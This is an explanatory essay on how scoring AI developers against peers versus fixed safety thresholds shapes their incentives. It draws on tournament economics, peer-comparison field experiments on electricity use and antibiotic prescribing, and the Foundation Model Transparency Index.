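# Relative benchmarking of AI safety performance and its effects on incentives

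## Two ways to score safety: against peers and against a fixed standard

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence now receive public marks for safety. Research groups and campaigners grade the companies' policies, testers send AI models dangerous requests and publish rankings of the results, and some companies refer to their competitors' conduct in their own safety rules. Most of these exercises compare developers with one another. Comparative scoring is much older than the AI industry and has been used for hospitals, cars and nuclear plants. The effect of comparative scoring on safety depends on what companies do once they know how they rank.

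An example shows how scoring developers against each other differs from scoring them against a fixed standard. Suppose five hypothetical developers receive safety scores out of 100, and a year later every score has halved.

| Developer | Score, year 1 | Rank, year 1 | Score, year 2 | Rank, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 45 | 1 |
| B | 82 | 2 | 41 | 2 |
| C | 74 | 3 | 37 | 3 |
| D | 70 | 4 | 35 | 4 |
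| E | 64 | 5 | 32 | 5 |

A newspaper that prints only the ranks would print the same list in both years, but a regulator with a pass mark of 60 would pass all five developers in the first year and fail them all in the second.

The newspaper and the regulator measure scores against different things, or *reference points*. A *relative benchmark* is a score or rule whose reference point is what other developers, firms or products do. An *absolute threshold* is a fixed level of safety or risk that a developer must meet whatever the others do.

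### Which peers, and how the two kinds mix

Rank is the crudest relative benchmark. Developer C is third with 74 points and would be third with anything from 71 to 81, so its safety can improve or decline considerably without changing its rank. A comparison with the peer average, which was 76 in year 1, reflects every point C gains or loses, but it also shifts when other developers' scores change. If A slipped from 90 to 79, C would be above average without having done anything. Developers can also be compared with the best performer. C has 82% of A's score in both years, but this method gives A no higher score to aim for. A company can instead compare itself with a single competitor, but the result depends on which one it chooses, since C looks careless next to A but careful next to E. Some AI developers do something like this when they consider only *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds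 over a stated baseline such as a rival's model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the *safety frameworks* of twelve developers. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which *safeguards* (filters, monitoring, security and other measures that reduce a model's risk) those capabilities trigger. The paper used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. An imaginary developer that matched the highest mark any company earned on each criterion would score 54%.

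A company at 30% would therefore be far above its typical peer, close behind the leader, a little over halfway to what its peers have jointly shown to be possible, and less than a third of the way to full marks. Comparing companies with their peers doesn't help on some criteria. For example, all twelve companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so they tie for first place and none has made a promise the others could copy.

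Many schemes combine the two approaches. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a fixed scale but presents its results as a ranking. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies from A to F on "absolute performance standards". The key findings begin by saying that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "stay on top", followed by Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth. Readers have to look further to see how the companies did against the fixed standard. In the two-page summary, the best grade for existential safety, which concerns catastrophe from far more capable AI, is a D+, and six of the nine companies have an F.

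The two methods can also be combined the other way, by using peers' practice to set a *floor*, a minimum that applies to everyone, whatever their rank. Suppose a regulator sets the legal minimum at 64, the lowest score among the five invented developers in year 1. If the minimum stays at 64, it works as an absolute threshold, and all five developers break the law in year 2. If the regulator recalculates it every year, it falls to 32 and all five comply. Rules that require the "best available technology" are also mixed, since they bind every firm but base the requirement on what some firm has already made to work. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists such rules among the ways established industries decide that a risk is acceptable.

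### What a fixed line offers, and why AI developers struggle to draw one

Regulators in several dangerous industries state how much risk is too much. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries set two limits like these, which gives companies a reason to do better than the minimum. Between the limits, a company must keep reducing risk until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

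Koessler and colleagues argue for such risk thresholds in AI because they address harm to society and are set in advance. A company that sets its limit before seeing a test result has less room to persuade itself afterwards that whatever it found is tolerable. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit limit makes any later weakening visible.

Risk is hard to estimate because past AI incidents supply little data, the worst outcomes are rare, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. And a company that may release a model only if the estimated risk is low has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues concluded that developers should use risk thresholds to help set *capability thresholds*, and should base decisions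 mainly on the capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, for instance at helping someone acquire a biological weapon, beyond which a developer must add safeguards. Relying on capability thresholds has become the usual practice, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), with the drawback that capability is used as a proxy for risk and nobody states how likely or severe the harm would be.

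It has proved hard to tell whether a model has crossed even these simpler lines, which limits their use as a fixed standard. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its own framework, described a "zone of ambiguity" around them. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a lengthy laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company says it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for getting anyone else to act.

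Ranking companies against each other requires less agreement about risk than scoring them against a fixed standard. Two experts who disagree widely about the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic can still agree that one company tests its models more thoroughly than another. Economists have a formal version of this argument, in which comparison with peers filters out the difficulties they all share. Stelling and colleagues also point out that when one company commits to a measure, the others find it harder to call that measure impractical or premature. A ranking is also short enough for a headline, and the Future of Life Institute lists the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters among the outlets that featured the December 2025 edition of its ranking.

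Scoring against peers has the drawback shown in the table. Developer A ranks first whether it scores 90 or 45, so nobody can tell from its rank whether either score is safe enough. The peer standard can also fall through *baseline drift*, the gradual decline that happens when people judge each case against the last one they accepted. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of a "boiling frog" version of this in AI, in which shifting baselines let total risk rise across the industry undetected.

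If nobody can yet measure companies against a fixed standard, better science could eventually make that possible, though perhaps only after companies have made the decisions that mattered. However good the measurements become, a rank will still show only how safe companies are relative to one another.

### Race to the top or race to adequacy

The usual fear about competition in AI is a race to the bottom. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that when being first brings an advantage, each company has a reason to invest less in responsible development than it would without rivals, even if every company would prefer a more careful industry. The hope for relative benchmarks is a *race to the top*, in which companies competing for a reputation for safety all become safer.

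Anthropic made this argument repeatedly in 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in July that the safety measures in the company's new model, Claude 2, contributed to a "race to the top", and said he hoped others would go further. That September the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a major AI company. The announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, described how the policy could create such a race. Anthropic would have to pause training of more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind, so it would need to solve safety problems to keep growing. If all the leading developers adopted such a rule, competition to build better models would also push them to solve safety problems. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, from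 the same autumn, added a role for governments, which would turn the best parts of each company's framework into regulation.

The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, gives a fuller account. One company adopts a better practice, customers, the public and people choosing where to work respond to it, and rivals copy it to keep up. The first company then loses its advantage and must find a new one, which keeps the race going. In this account, it doesn't matter who wins as long as companies all copy each other's good practices.

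There is some evidence of copying. Anthropic reported in 2026 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies had added comparable filters to block help with biological weapons. But Anthropic was assessing its own influence, and the timing alone doesn't show whether the other companies imitated it or responded to the same outside pressure. The evidence also mostly shows that the frameworks exist. By the end of 2025, the median framework still scored 18% on Stelling and colleagues' scale.

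Amodei did not treat comparison as sufficient. In the 2023 testimony, Amodei also asked Congress for an absolute threshold, in the form of tests that every model would have to pass before deployment. In the interview, Amodei pointed out that for some dangers it makes no difference if three companies out of five are safe and the other two are not.

The rival prediction is a *race to adequacy*, in which firms converge on the level that looks acceptable beside their peers, whether or not it is safe enough. In the invented example, A can let its score fall from 90 to 83 and still be first. If B notices and relaxes too, A can relax again. After enough rounds, the scores reach their year 2 levels without any firm changing rank. This is a hypothesis, and it is about as easy to construct the opposite one, in which E is embarrassed to be last and catches up with D, which forces D to improve. Both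 could happen at once in the same industry, with the lowest scores rising while the highest fall. Only evidence about how scored firms behave can show which of these happens.

Some of that evidence has to be about the scores themselves, because of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after monetary statistics had stopped tracking inflation once central banks targeted them. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to Strathern in 1997. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage depends on the gap between the measure and the true goal, particularly on how likely very large gaps are. If they are likely enough, pushing the measure ever higher becomes useless for the goal (the weak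 form) or harmful to it (the strong form). *Gaming* means raising a score without raising the safety it is meant to measure. A company can game a framework score by adding a paragraph to a policy, and a fixed threshold by producing the kind of flattering risk estimates that worried Koessler and colleagues. *Complacency*, which can occur without gaming, is the reduced effort of a firm that learns it is already ahead of its peers.

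### Who acts on a score

A safety score changes little unless people who matter to the company, most obviously its customers, act on it. Askell and colleagues explain that market pressure produces safe products when buyers can judge safety and will pay for it, but that AI buyers are badly placed to judge, much as airline passengers cannot inspect aviation software. A published score gives buyers a way to judge, but it doesn't address a second problem the paper raises, which is harm to people who never bought the product. Its example is a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. Nearly all the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would be non-customers, so customers acting in their own interest put little pressure on companies to reduce the risks that most worry safety researchers.

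Staff may be a stronger source of pressure. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei described AI researchers as sophisticated judges who look at substance. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers respond to public evaluation particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Investors can use the same scores to estimate their exposure to AI-related risks.

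Governments can also attach penalties. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. But the fines are for breaking the company's own promises, so a company that makes a weak promise and keeps it owes nothing under that provision. A low mark from an outside scorer carries no fine, and companies can decline to take part. Four of the nine companies in the July 2026 index (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Of those four, all but Alibaba received failing grades.

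## What theory and field experiments predict about scoring against peers

Customers, staff, investors and governments can all make a high safety rank valuable to a company. How hard the company works for that rank depends on how close its rivals are. Lazear and Rosen (1981) developed a simple model of this in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* to explain executive pay. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though their skills are much the same as the day before. Lazear and Rosen treated the president's salary as a prize that makes everyone lower down work harder. Their model fits any contest in which the reward depends only on rank, not on the margin of victory.

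### A tournament between two firms

Suppose two firms compete for first place in a safety ranking. A firm's score is its starting position plus its effort plus luck, such as which flaws the testers happen to find. The firm with the higher score wins a prize worth W, and the other gets nothing. An effort of e costs the firm e²/2, so the marginal cost of effort is e, which rises as the firm does more.

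Extra effort changes the result only when the two scores would otherwise have been almost tied. For that to happen, luck has to cancel the first firm's lead, meaning its head start plus any difference in effort. Write g(lead) for the probability density of the difference in luck at that point. A small extra unit of effort then raises the chance of winning by g(lead), which is worth W × g(lead) to the firm. The firm keeps adding effort until the next unit costs as much as it is worth:

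*effort = W × g(lead)*

The firm that is behind makes the same calculation. If luck is equally likely to favour either side, the density is the same for a deficit of 2 as for a lead of 2, so both firms make the same effort. Their efforts cancel, leaving the lead equal to the head start.

Let W be 5, and let each firm's luck follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The difference in luck then has a standard deviation of √2, and its density is 0.282 at zero and 0.104 at 2. Two firms that start level each make an effort of 5 × 0.282, or 1.41. If one starts 2 points ahead, both efforts drop to 5 × 0.104, or 0.52. The leader now wins 92% of the time, so neither firm has much to gain by trying harder. An uneven contest therefore weakens the laggard's incentive as well as the leader's.

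More accurate scoring doesn't fix this. If testers cut the standard deviation of each firm's luck to 0.8, evenly matched firms would work harder (1.76), but firms 2 points apart would work even less than before (0.37), because luck would be less likely to overturn the lead.

The leader and the laggard reduce their effort equally here because the contest happens only once. In an unpublished paper, *A Theory of Rivalry*, Rasmusen (1989) modeled two rivals who compete repeatedly and found that the leader works harder than the laggard in every period except the last. Both still work hardest when they are level.

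This gives some support to the race-to-the-top argument. If rivals copy the leader's best practices, the gap closes, and in the example both firms go from 0.52 back to 1.41. Lazear and Rosen propose handicaps for uneven contests. Taking 2 points off the leader's score would have the same effect as closing the gap, and so would ranking firms by their improvement since last year. But buyers couldn't use a handicapped score to find the safer product, and a firm that improved a lot this year would find it harder to stand out next year.

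### The same firm facing a pass mark

If the firm has no rival and instead wins the same prize of 5 for reaching a fixed score, the rule for effort is the same, except that only the firm's own luck matters and the lead is the distance between its expected score and the pass mark. Effort changes that distance, so effort appears on both sides of the equation, but the equation is easy to solve numerically.

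A firm that starts 1 point short of the mark makes an effort of 1.63, more than either firm in the level tournament, and passes 74% of the time. A firm that starts 2 points above the mark makes an effort of only 0.18, because it would pass 98% of the time with no effort. A firm that starts 4 points short makes almost no effort, because raising its expected score to the mark would cost 8, more than the prize.

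| Starting distance | Tournament: effort of each firm when one is this far ahead | Pass mark: effort of a firm this far below | Pass mark: effort of a firm this far above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.63 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.99 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.03 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

A tournament motivates little effort when firms are far apart, and a pass mark motivates little when a firm is far above or below the mark. If two firms are level with each other but 4 points short of a safe score, the pass mark induces no effort, while the tournament induces an effort of 1.41 from each. One of them will then win a safety prize, though neither is likely to be safe. If one firm is instead 1 point above the mark and the other 1 point below, the lower firm makes an effort of 1.63 to pass but only 0.52 to win a tournament.

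Lazear and Rosen showed that a well-chosen standard can draw out as much effort as a well-chosen contest, but choosing the standard is difficult. In the table, a regulator who sets it 2 points above a firm's starting position gets the most effort this prize can induce, and one who sets it 3 points above gets almost none. To set the standard well, the regulator must know roughly where the firms are and what improvement costs them, while the organisers of a ranking don't need to know either.

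A regulator can also raise the stakes by requiring firms to pass the test before they can sell the product. Passing may then be worth most of a firm's business. With a prize of 20 instead of 5, the firm that starts 4 points short makes an effort of 4.97 and passes 83% of the time. How firms respond to a published pass mark with little money or reputation attached is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to a licensing rule.

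A third scheme, which Lazear and Rosen call a piece rate, avoids both failures in theory. It pays the firm a fixed amount for every point it scores, so the firm's effort doesn't depend on where it starts or what its rivals do. But a piece rate needs a scale on which every point is worth the same, whereas a contest only needs judges who can say which of two performances was better. Lazear and Rosen expected piece rates where output is easy to measure, as with sales staff, and contests where it is hard to measure, as with executives. AI safety is closer to the second case because it is also hard to measure.

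### What comparison with peers does well

In the example, luck affected each firm separately, but some shocks affect every firm. Suppose someone publishes a new trick for getting AI models to ignore their safety training, and it works on every company's models, so all the scores fall. A company that worked hard all year might then miss a fixed target score, but its rank would hardly change.

Bengt Holmström gave this argument its general form in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In Holmström's analysis, competition between people is useful only because comparing them helps an employer separate their efforts from the circumstances they share. Lazear and Rosen put the trade-off in terms of variance. Comparing two firms removes the variance from shared shocks but doubles the variance from private luck, because each firm's luck counts. Comparing one firm with a fixed mark counts private luck only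 once but leaves in the shared shocks. The ranking is therefore the less noisy measure of effort if shared shocks vary more than private luck does.

Adding a shared shock with a standard deviation of 2 to the example leaves effort in the level tournament at 1.41, but the most effort the regulator can get from a firm by setting a pass mark falls from 1.99 to 0.89.

For safety, though, filtering out shared shocks has a drawback as well as a benefit. If the new trick works on every model, the ranking won't show that the public is in more danger than before.

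Comparison can also show a regulator what is achievable. Suppose an insurer pays each hospital whatever it spends on a hip operation. A hospital that saves $1,000 per operation receives $1,000 less, so it has no reason to look for savings. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms. The hospital would then keep the $1,000, and the payment would fall for everyone as other hospitals made savings too. In this model, each firm cuts its costs by the amount that is best for society, even though the regulator doesn't need to know how low costs could go. The method also extends to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. Shleifer noted that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, already used a very similar scheme to pay hospitals by diagnosis.

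A safety regulator could likewise point to rivals' safeguards when a company calls them unworkable. But this shows only which safeguards some firm has already found worth adopting. AI developers have less reason to look for better safeguards than hospitals have to look for savings, because a hospital profits directly from every dollar it saves, while a developer gains from making its model safer only if someone rewards it.

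The last advantage of ranking is that the test doesn't have to be equally hard every year. Under a fixed pass mark it does, or the mark changes meaning, so examiners reuse questions or formats and teachers teach to them. In *Pay for Percentile*, Barlevy and Neal (2012) proposed paying teachers according to how their students rank within sets of comparable students. Since only the order matters, the authorities can write a completely new test every time. This makes it harder to teach to the test and removes the scale that someone could tamper with, which partly avoids the problem described by Goodhart's law.

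*Pay by Design* reports a randomised trial of the scheme in 216 schools in western China. Teachers paid according to their students' percentiles outperformed those paid according to their class's average score or average gain, and students throughout the class benefited. The trial compared three ways of ranking teachers, and no group worked towards a fixed standard, so it shows that the ranking method matters but leaves open whether ranking was the best approach.

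AI testers have the same problem as examiners, since companies can train models on published tests. Secret or fresh questions would help, but scores on new questions aren't comparable with last year's, so nobody could tell whether the whole industry had got safer. For schools, Barlevy and Neal proposed tracking absolute performance over time with a second test that doesn't affect teachers' pay, so teachers have no reason to distort the results. An equivalent for AI would be harder, because any safety result that becomes public can affect a company's reputation.

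### Collusion and sabotage

Contestants in Lazear and Rosen's model don't communicate or collude, and they don't know who their opponent will be when they decide how much to invest. These assumptions fit junior managers in a large economy better than a handful of AI companies whose staff know each other.

In the level tournament, each firm spends about 1 on effort and wins half the time, so it expects to gain 2.5 minus 1, or 1.5. If neither firm made any effort, each would still win half the time and would expect to gain 2.5, so both would benefit from a pact to stop trying. In a single contest the pact would probably collapse, because a firm that secretly made an effort of 1.06 would win 77% of the time and expect to gain 3.3. The pact might hold between firms that compete every year, because each can punish the other next year for breaking it this year.

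Firms scored against each other may not need a pact to slacken together. If there are only a few, each can see that its improvements provoke the others to respond, and that all would save money by leaving things as they are. The result would be a race to adequacy even though no firm was complacent or mistaken about the risk. Under a pass mark, firms gain nothing by slackening together, because one firm's idleness doesn't help another to pass, though they can still gain by lobbying together for a lower mark.

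A ranking also rewards sabotage. Only the gap between the scores matters, so lowering a rival's score by a point helps a company as much as raising its own by a point. An AI company could hold down a competitor's score without doing anything underhand, by hiring away its best safety researchers or by keeping quiet about a safety technique it could use. Keeping techniques quiet would hinder the race to the top, which relies on good practices spreading. The leader in the example wins 92% of the time while it is 2 points ahead, but only half the time once the other firm has caught up. It therefore has a strong reason to slow the copying, unless it cares about safety for its own sake or expects to be blamed for a competitor's accident.

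Some rivalry of this kind would be useful. A company that found and published dangerous flaws in its competitors' models would lower their scores, but it would also inform the public of real dangers. The harm comes from tactics that reduce a rival's actual safety.

Shareholders face a related problem when deciding how to pay managers. Aggarwal and Samwick (1996), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, argued that strategic interaction between firms limits how strongly shareholders should reward managers for performance. A manager whose bonus depends on beating the competition can earn it through a price war that leaves every firm poorer. Filtering out shared shocks is a good reason to compare firms, but a weaker one when the firms can cause those shocks themselves.

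### What households and doctors did when they learned their standing

Experimenters can't randomly assign AI companies to a ranking, but they have run similar experiments on electricity customers and doctors. The best known is by Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*. They read the electricity meters of 290 homes in San Marcos, California, and hung messages on the doors. Each message gave the household's electricity use, the neighbourhood average, and some ways to save energy. On a randomly chosen half of the messages, they also drew a happy face if the household had used less than average or a sad face if it had used more.

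| Household | Message | Use before (kWh a day) | Use in the following week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Comparison only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Comparison and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Comparison only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Comparison and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Heavy users cut back, but light users who received only the comparison used almost 9% more than before, which psychologists call the *boomerang effect*. Among light users who also received a happy face, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The pattern was much the same in the final readings, three weeks after the second message.

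The experiment's weakness is that every household received a comparison. A home may use little electricity one fortnight because the family is away, then more when they return, with or without a message. Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme readings to move towards the average, would produce both a fall among heavy users and a rise among light ones. *The power of regression to the mean* (2015) reports two similar studies, of students' fruit and snack consumption, that included groups who received no message. The comparisons had no effect in either study.

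Regression to the mean can't explain why the happy face made a difference, because the light users who got one were chosen at random. But the evidence for that difference is weak. The published statistics imply that the gap between the two groups of light users was 0.65 kWh a day in the first week, which could easily be chance, and 0.88 kWh a day at the final reading, which is only just large enough to be convincing.

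This trial led to a much larger set. The company Opower began mailing reports that compared a household's electricity use with that of about a hundred nearby homes of similar size. *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (Allcott, 2009) studied a trial of 78,492 homes in Minnesota, half of which received monthly reports, and found that the reports cut electricity use by about 2%. *Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) extended the analysis to 600,000 households across the United States and found the same average reduction. The heaviest-using tenth of households saved 6.3%. The lightest-using tenth saved 0.3%, so as a group they didn't boomerang by using more electricity. Regression to the mean doesn't explain these results because the trials had proper control groups.

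Opower had tried to prevent a boomerang by labelling lighter users "Great" or "Good" and adding smiley faces. Allcott compared households just on either side of the line between two categories and found that a better label made no significant difference to whether light users increased their consumption. This doesn't show what would have happened with no labels at all. Still, both the boomerang and the power of approval to prevent it are less certain than the 2007 experiment suggests. The more reliable finding is that comparison affects the worst performers much more than the best, which have less left to save.

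Even the 2% may not be due to the comparison. The reports also contained energy-saving tips and a record of the household's past use, and Allcott pointed out that the Minnesota trial couldn't separate their effects from the comparison's. According to the same paper, Connexus Energy, the electricity company in the trial, wanted the reports because a Minnesota law of 2007 required utilities to run programmes that reduced energy demand by 1.5% a year. The company was using a comparison between neighbours to meet an absolute threshold set by the state.

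Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested a more demanding reference point in a randomised trial, published in 2016, of several ways to reduce unneeded antibiotic prescriptions. Antibiotics don't help with most coughs and colds, but doctors often prescribe them. One group of doctors received emails comparing them with "top performers", the doctors who wrote the fewest unneeded prescriptions. Doctors who were only better than average therefore got no good news that might have led them to ease off. The trial ran for 18 months with 248 clinicians in 47 practices, according to Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017). At the end, clinicians who received the comparison prescribed antibiotics inappropriately 4.8% of the time, against 14.2% in the control practices. Some of that gap existed before the trial began, and Meeker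 and colleagues put the effect of the emails at about 5 percentage points.

A smaller pilot of the same remedies had been less encouraging. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* found no significant link between the fall and any of the remedies, including the comparison with peers. All the doctors had taken a course on when to prescribe and knew they were in a study, which may have been enough to cause the fall.

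Other health authorities avoided reassuring good performers by writing only to bad ones. NEJM Journal Watch describes how England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to general practices in the top fifth for antibiotic prescribing and told them that 80% of practices in their area prescribed less. Prescribing in the practices that received the letter fell by about 3%. In a Canadian trial of 3,465 physicians in the highest-prescribing quarter, one letter with a peer comparison cut prescribing by 5%, according to the NHS's *Effect of Antibiotic-Prescribing Feedback to High-Volume Primary Care Physicians*.

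The effects partly fade when the messages stop. Infection Control Today reported that a year after the end of Meeker and colleagues' trial, the rate among doctors who had received comparisons had risen from 4.8% to 6.3%, still well below the control practices' 11.8%. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* followed 29 other practices that had combined peer comparison with teaching. Their prescribing rate fell from 35.2% before the programme to 23.0% during it, then rose to 28.9% afterwards. Electricity users kept more of the improvement. *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014) found that savings shrank by 10–20% a year among households whose reports stopped after two years.

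### From many households to a few firms

These experiments measured things that are easy to measure. When two of Schultz and colleagues' assistants read the same electricity meter, their readings agreed almost perfectly, and a household can lower the reading only by drawing less power. AI safety can't be measured this way, so a company that wants a better score can improve either its safety or its paperwork, and the experiments can't show which it would choose. The doctors' trials are more like AI safety scoring, since a doctor can change the diagnosis on a form to make a prescription look appropriate, but those doctors had little money at stake.

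The peer comparison in the antibiotic trials also rested on an agreed standard. Medical guidelines set out when antibiotics are inappropriate, so everyone knew that the best possible score was zero inappropriate prescriptions, and doctors who copied the top performers were moving towards it. In an AI safety ranking, even the top performer may be far from safe, so copying it may not make other developers safe.

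Group size also matters. A household compared with a hundred neighbours can't noticeably change the average, but in a group of five companies, a company whose score falls by 10 points lowers the average by 2, which makes its own decline look smaller. Neighbours also don't compete for customers, and turning off the lights takes almost no effort, whereas an AI company might have to delay a product while a competitor releases one.

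Some of these motives probably carry over from households to AI developers. Allcott listed three reasons why a comparison might change a household's behaviour: people may enjoy being thriftier than their neighbours, they may be willing to do their share for the climate if others do theirs, and they may learn from their neighbours' bills that saving is easier than they thought. Companies may feel little pride, but the other two reasons easily apply to them. An AI developer that sees its rivals paying for a safeguard learns that the safeguard is affordable and that it won't be alone in paying for it. If its rivals do without the safeguard, the developer learns the opposite and could drop it even if it hasn't become complacent. Allcott expected these same two motives to produce a boomerang among light users.

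In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2018), a retrospective on their experiment, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues cite a study in which one group of households used more electricity after receiving Opower's reports. These households were politically conservative, used more electricity than their neighbours, gave nothing to environmental groups and didn't pay for renewable power. Schultz and colleagues suggest that they saw conservation as something other kinds of people did. The programme still saved energy overall, which is a fair way to judge it because a kilowatt-hour saved in one house makes up for one wasted in another. But there are only a handful of AI developers, and any of them could cause a catastrophe. If one became less safe after being scored against its peers, the added risk could outweigh improvements at all the others.

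## The Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few scorecards of AI companies that have run long enough to show what companies do after they learn their rank. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have published it three times since October 2023. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, that people can adapt to many uses. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) said they hoped to encourage developers to share more information, so the index was meant to change companies' behaviour as well as measure it.

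### One hundred yes-or-no questions

The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions, called *indicators*, about one flagship model from each developer. Each yes earns a point. Some indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, human labour and electricity. Others cover the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The rest cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

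Two researchers score every answer separately and settle their disagreements by discussion. Each company then sees its provisional scores and can contest them, or publish more information, before the final scores come out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that this stage raised the average score by almost 10 points that year. The final scores appear side by side in a ranked chart, so the index combines a fixed scale with a comparison between companies.

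The three editions differ in ways that make their averages hard to compare.

| Edition | Developers scored | Source of the evidence | Indicators | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | Original 100 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14, all of which agreed to take part | Developers wrote reports, which could include new information | Same 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies wrote reports; researchers wrote the other six | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged | 40.7 |

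The index measures disclosure rather than safety. A company earns the same point for publishing alarming test results as for publishing reassuring ones. OpenAI's one new disclosure in 2024 was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) also report in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that they usually rounded half-points up and gave developers points for stating explicitly that they did not share something.

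Most of the indicators have little to do with safety. In 2025, 22 of the 100 covered risks, safeguards or monitoring after release. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second overall with 72 points but earned only 40% of the points for risks and 40% for model safeguards. OpenAI came seventh with 35 points but earned 60% for risks and 80% for safeguards. A reader who used the overall ranking to judge safety, or even openness about safety, would put these two companies in the wrong order.

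Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) made a related complaint about the first edition in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, published on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that favours open models. They argued that the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Documentation can still help safety, since outsiders can only check tests that they can see, but a rise in the index is at most a first step towards safer models.

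### The rise in 2024

All eight developers that appeared in both of the first two editions improved, by 19 points on average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, rose from 25 to 75, while OpenAI rose by one point. The index scored both companies on the same models as in 2023, so AI21 Labs's gain did not come from a new model.

Much of the rise came from information that developers disclosed during the scoring process. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that each developer released previously non-public information for an average of 16.6 indicators. This added 14.2 points to the mean score. Without it, the 2024 mean would have been about 44, 7 points above the 2023 mean. That difference could reflect documents that companies had published in the meantime, facts that the researchers had missed in 2023, or the different set of companies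 scored.

Voluntary participation probably raised the 2024 mean. The researchers asked 19 developers for reports and scored only the 14 that supplied them, so a company that expected a low score could avoid it by declining. Cohere and Inflection, which had both received scores in 2023, declined, and Inflection had been one of the three lowest scorers.

The index very likely caused the gains that came from newly released information, because the companies released it in reports the researchers had requested or in documents they updated in response. Some of this information was substantial. Writer disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. AI21 Labs published its first model card (a document describing a model's properties and limits) for a model already in the 2023 index.

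It is less clear whether the *ranking* caused the gains. If embarrassing scores in 2023 had led companies to improve, those companies should have been well ahead of companies that had never been scored. But the six newcomers averaged 57.5, only a point lower than the eight repeat developers. Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison because it had shown a large difference in an earlier audit of face-recognition systems. A year after a 2017 audit, three companies it had named had greatly reduced the gaps in their systems' error rates between demographic groups, while two companies it had left out still had large gaps.

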